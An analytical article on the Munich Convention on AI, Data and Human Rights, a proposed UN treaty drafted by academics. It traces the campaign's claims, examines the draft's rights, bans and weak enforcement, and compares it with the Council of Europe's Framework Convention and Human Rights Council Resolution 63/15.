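The Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights is a proposal for a United Nations treaty on artificial intelligence. It would oblige governments to ban some uses of AI, regulate others and hold companies responsible for harm their systems cause abroad, which the EU's AI Act largely does not address. Academics wrote the text, and it is not legally binding. In their white paper arguing for the convention, Kriebitz and Corrigan credit the published draft to themselves and Auxane Boch, with Kriebitz as first author.

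### From the summit to the Human Rights Council

The IEAI and Globethics, an ethics foundation in Geneva, held a one-day summit for experts at TUM on 16 July 2024. According to the IEAI's *International AI and Human Rights Summit*, they discussed which uses of AI violate human rights and should be off limits, and how the needs of multinational companies differ from those of public bodies. They also worked on a second version of the convention. The organisers described it at this stage as a framework for the human rights responsibilities of organisations that develop AI, which sounds more like a code for companies than a treaty between states.

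By October, the institute had put the draft online and invited comments until the end of the year. The IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) credits the draft's ideas to more than 50 experts who attended the summit. The ultimate goal was to take the convention to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025.

Kriebitz and Corrigan's white paper appeared on 20 February 2025. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab (2025) announced that the paper would be presented at a side event of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 20–21 March. Governments or non-governmental organisations hold side events alongside Council sessions. The Council's member states need not attend and do not vote on anything there.

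The organisers later made the event sound grander. The IEAI wrote that the draft was "formally presented at the UN Human Rights Council", and Brand (2025), in *International policy dialogue*, called the event an "official presentation to the UN Human Rights Council". A reader could easily conclude that the Council had taken up the draft as official business, which a side event does not involve. Both descriptions come from supporters of the treaty. The IEAI's *Aligning AI and Human Rights* lists the plan to take the convention to the Council as part of the institute's research work.

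In August 2025 Kriebitz and Brand took the campaign to Stellenbosch, South Africa, where they organised a meeting. The Gambia's ambassador to the UN, the German foreign ministry's coordinator for AI governance and the chief information officer of the Cherokee Nation took part. They discussed collective rights, linguistic diversity and how a UN treaty would fit with an African convention on AI that is also in development. Brand reports "broad consensus" on the urgent need for a binding global framework. But the organisers already supported such a treaty and chose whom to invite, so the consensus is weak evidence of how many governments would sign one.

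Four institutions, including the IEAI and LMU, organised an invitation-only roundtable in Munich on 21 May 2026. The IEAI's report on the meeting lists Kriebitz among the organisers. In its notice *Roundtable "AI Governance in a Fragmented Landscape"*, the LBI-GMR, an Austrian human rights institute that co-organised the meeting, promised a strategic report and ideas on how to "advance negotiations" on the convention. There is no sign that states had begun negotiations. The notice also calls the text a "draft UN Convention", although the UN did not draft it.

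The IEAI's description of the text has also changed. In 2024, the institute wrote that the convention was "not establishing a binding framework" and was meant to start a debate. By August 2025, it called the text a draft for "a binding international treaty". The institute's ambitions had clearly grown, though the two statements are compatible, since a draft treaty binds nobody until states adopt and ratify it.

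Several of the white paper's leading contributors also work on the AI & Human Rights Index, a project of the AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers, which lists Kriebitz as a co-editor. In February 2025, the lab announced the Index as its next publication. The title suggests a reference work on how AI affects particular rights, but neither the announcement nor the lab's profile of Kriebitz gives more detail about its purpose or shows whether it has been published.

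### What the draft contains

The draft defines AI systems, their life cycle and data. It also sets out prohibited uses and the areas of life where AI needs special care because people's rights depend on them. Kriebitz and Corrigan include health care, employment, education, the courts, policing and public administration among these areas. They also single out decisions that no remedy can undo, especially where someone's life is at stake.

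Kriebitz and Corrigan want the treaty to oblige states to guarantee people the right to opt out of AI systems, obtain an explanation of a decision that affects them, contest it and seek a remedy. States would only have to "consider" the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their personal data erased, and the right to know that an algorithm has made a decision. This ranking is odd, because someone who doesn't know that software turned down her loan can hardly ask how the software decided or opt out of it.

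The white paper also calls for "neurorights", which would protect people's brain activity from machines that can read or alter it. Chile added such protection to its constitution in 2021. Kriebitz and Corrigan say they mainly want to apply existing rights to AI, not create new ones. That is plausible for privacy and equal treatment, but a general right to opt out of AI would be new in most countries.

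Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. Kriebitz and Corrigan want a special rapporteur to monitor and investigate harm from AI. Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. They can visit a country if its government agrees, and can publish their findings, but they cannot fine a company or make a state change its law. National courts and regulators would have to do most of the enforcing.

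Kriebitz and Corrigan think a treaty might prohibit some uses of AI, including making sexual images of people without their consent. They see such images as an attack on personal autonomy and dignity, and note that they disproportionately affect women and children. Suppose a man uses an image generator, run by a company in another country, to make a sexual picture of a woman he knows. The treaty would oblige his state to outlaw what he did, rather than punish him directly, and would oblige states to hold the company accountable for harm outside its home country. The woman could seek a remedy, and could have the picture erased if her state had chosen to adopt a right to be forgotten. If the governments did nothing, the special rapporteur could criticise them publicly.

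Deciding exactly what the state should ban is difficult because the same generator also makes harmless pictures. Kriebitz and Corrigan write that a violation depends more on how someone uses AI than on the technology. A ban on the use would let the state prosecute the man, if the police can find him. To hold the company responsible, the law would also have to specify what safeguards an image generator needs, which the white paper does not discuss.

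Kriebitz and Corrigan also suggest a ban on AI that enables misinformation, but a government that jails critics for spreading "false news" could claim that the treaty required it. They recognize this danger, writing in a footnote on the UN's Global Digital Compact that terms such as misinformation need careful definition because of freedom of expression.

### The case for a new treaty

Kriebitz and Corrigan mainly criticise the existing rules for being fragmented. The EU and South Korea have passed broad laws on AI, while many countries have none, so a multinational company may protect people in one country and neglect them in another. Governments can also revoke national rules quickly. In January 2025, a month before the white paper came out, Donald Trump revoked the American executive order on safe and trustworthy AI.

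They also object that Europe and North America have dominated the rule-making. Their own project partly shares this problem, since it began in Munich and only five of the white paper's 24 contributors list an affiliation in Africa, Lebanon or India. Holding the next big meeting in Stellenbosch was a sensible response.

Their more original argument is that most rules deal with one person and one AI system at a time. This works for a job applicant whom hiring software has treated unfairly, but less well if a company trains a language model on an indigenous people's stories without asking. Perhaps no individual owns the stories, so nobody has a claim, even though the community has lost control of them. A 2007 UN declaration recognises indigenous peoples' right to protect their heritage, but it is not a treaty.

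Looking only at the finished system, even with thorough tests for bias, also misses harm to the people who help make it or live near its data centres. The white paper returns to Kriebitz's earlier interest in supply chains, tracing AI hardware to the cobalt and copper mines of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where more than 40,000 children work in mining. It describes data workers in Kenya who look at traumatic material for inadequate pay, and protests in Chile and Uruguay over data centres that threaten local drinking water.

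Supply chain laws in Germany and the EU already deal with some of these problems, but Kriebitz and Corrigan consider the laws too general for AI. Their argument is not very convincing for mining, since a child in a cobalt mine needs the same protection whether the metal ends up in a data centre or an electric car. It is more convincing for data work, where the people at risk are doing a job that exists largely because of AI.

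### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Kriebitz and Corrigan write very little about people losing control of advanced AI. Their warning about "diminished human control" is that hospitals, public offices or armies may hand decisions to software and find it harder to step in when something goes wrong. They discuss autonomous weapons mainly as a problem for the laws of war. Artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task that a person can, comes up once, as a hypothetical technology. They do not discuss AI systems resisting human control or causing a global catastrophe.

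Their treaty could be extended to such risks. They want a "living document" with regular updates and broadly worded clauses, so that states could respond to unforeseen dangers. But a treaty meant to prevent a loss of control would probably need rules, such as compulsory safety tests, that apply before developers release their most powerful systems. The white paper proposes none for this purpose.

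Some at the UN have since gone further. Stanciuc reported in September (*UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026) that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had warned of existential risk and called for agreed international limits. He also objected that very few men control the technology, with almost no limits on their power. The Munich summit had discussed red lines two years earlier, but only for uses that violate human rights.

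### The Council of Europe's treaty

A treaty on AI and human rights already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention for signature on 5 September 2024, seven weeks after the Munich summit. Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, explains how the treaty works and gives its text in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

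The Framework Convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It excludes national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet in use is also mostly exempt. Kriebitz and Corrigan criticise the convention for leaving out autonomous weapons and cross-border harm, and for paying too little attention to groups other than children and disabled people. They want a UN treaty to fill these gaps, although on weapons they mainly ask that the treaty be consistent with the separate talks under the laws of war.

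The Framework Convention gives states more choice about how to treat other companies. A state must address the risks from these companies' AI, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do. The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU meet this obligation through the AI Act and other EU law, so a European company would notice little change. The Munich proposal is stricter because it would require states to hold multinational companies accountable for their AI worldwide.

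The two texts differ most in legal status. As of late 2026, the Munich text is still a draft that no state can sign. Governments negotiated the Framework Convention, which had 37 signatories by January 2025, counting the 27 EU states for which the European Commission signed. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU had not yet concluded the treaty, its equivalent of ratification, when the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) came out in June. Rotenberg's account and the Commission's proposal don't show whether the treaty has received the five ratifications since then.

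States could build on the Framework Convention instead of writing a new treaty. Countries outside Europe can join it, and its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so states could add one on supply chains or indigenous peoples. The best reason for a new treaty is probably political. The United States, Japan and several Latin American countries took part in drafting the Framework Convention as observers, but China, India and the African states did not, and they may want a say in a treaty's text before they accept it.

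### Resolution 63/15

On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, on AI and human rights, without a vote. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regional groups sponsored it. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the law professor Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Four earlier resolutions, beginning in 2019, dealt with new digital technologies more generally.

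Under the resolution, states should consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and take appropriate measures against harm. They should also allow for differences between countries, help other states take part in regulating AI, and ensure access to information about AI systems. The preamble supports human rights due diligence, human oversight and effective remedies. It also mentions some wider problems that concern Kriebitz and Corrigan, including labour standards, the environment and languages with little digital data.

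These requests don't start work on a treaty. They leave each government to make its own rules, and Council resolutions are not binding. When the Council wanted a treaty on business and human rights in 2014, it set up a working group of governments to negotiate one.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it "falls short in several ways". One problem is that the wording leaves a lot to governments' discretion. A state could consider human rights, take the measures it thought appropriate and change very little without breaching a binding duty.

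Shany's account does not connect the resolution to the Munich draft. The preamble draws on UN treaties, the UN Guiding Principles and the Global Digital Compact, which Kriebitz and Corrigan also use, so similar language is to be expected. The campaign's appearance in Geneva 18 months earlier is not evidence that it influenced the text.

### Would states ratify and enforce it?

Kriebitz and Corrigan admit that no universally accepted authority can enforce international law, but they argue that it has still brought about great changes. The principle of self-determination in the UN Charter helped to end colonial rule, and they credit the Convention on the Rights of the Child with an effect on child mortality. They also argue that non-binding resolutions can gradually shape what states accept as law. They therefore plan to begin with a UN General Assembly resolution that sets out the principles,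 and to negotiate a treaty afterwards.

This is a fair reply to the claim that treaties are useless without a world police force, but it is weaker evidence that states would ratify the Munich Convention. Governments were still negotiating the treaty on business and human rights more than ten years after the Council set up its working group, and a treaty on AI would affect national security as well as business. The revoked American order shows why national rules are fragile, but a government that has just dropped its own rules is unlikely to accept stricter ones from the UN.

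A treaty without the United States could still do some good. The United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which almost every other state has joined. States that ratified a treaty on AI could require foreign companies to follow their rules in order to do business in those states. They would have much less power over how American or Chinese companies develop their systems at home, or what they sell to countries that did not join.

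Even the first step in Kriebitz and Corrigan's plan may be difficult. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. Seven weeks earlier, the Human Rights Council had agreed without a vote that AI should respect human rights, so states evidently find it much harder to agree on what the UN should do about AI.
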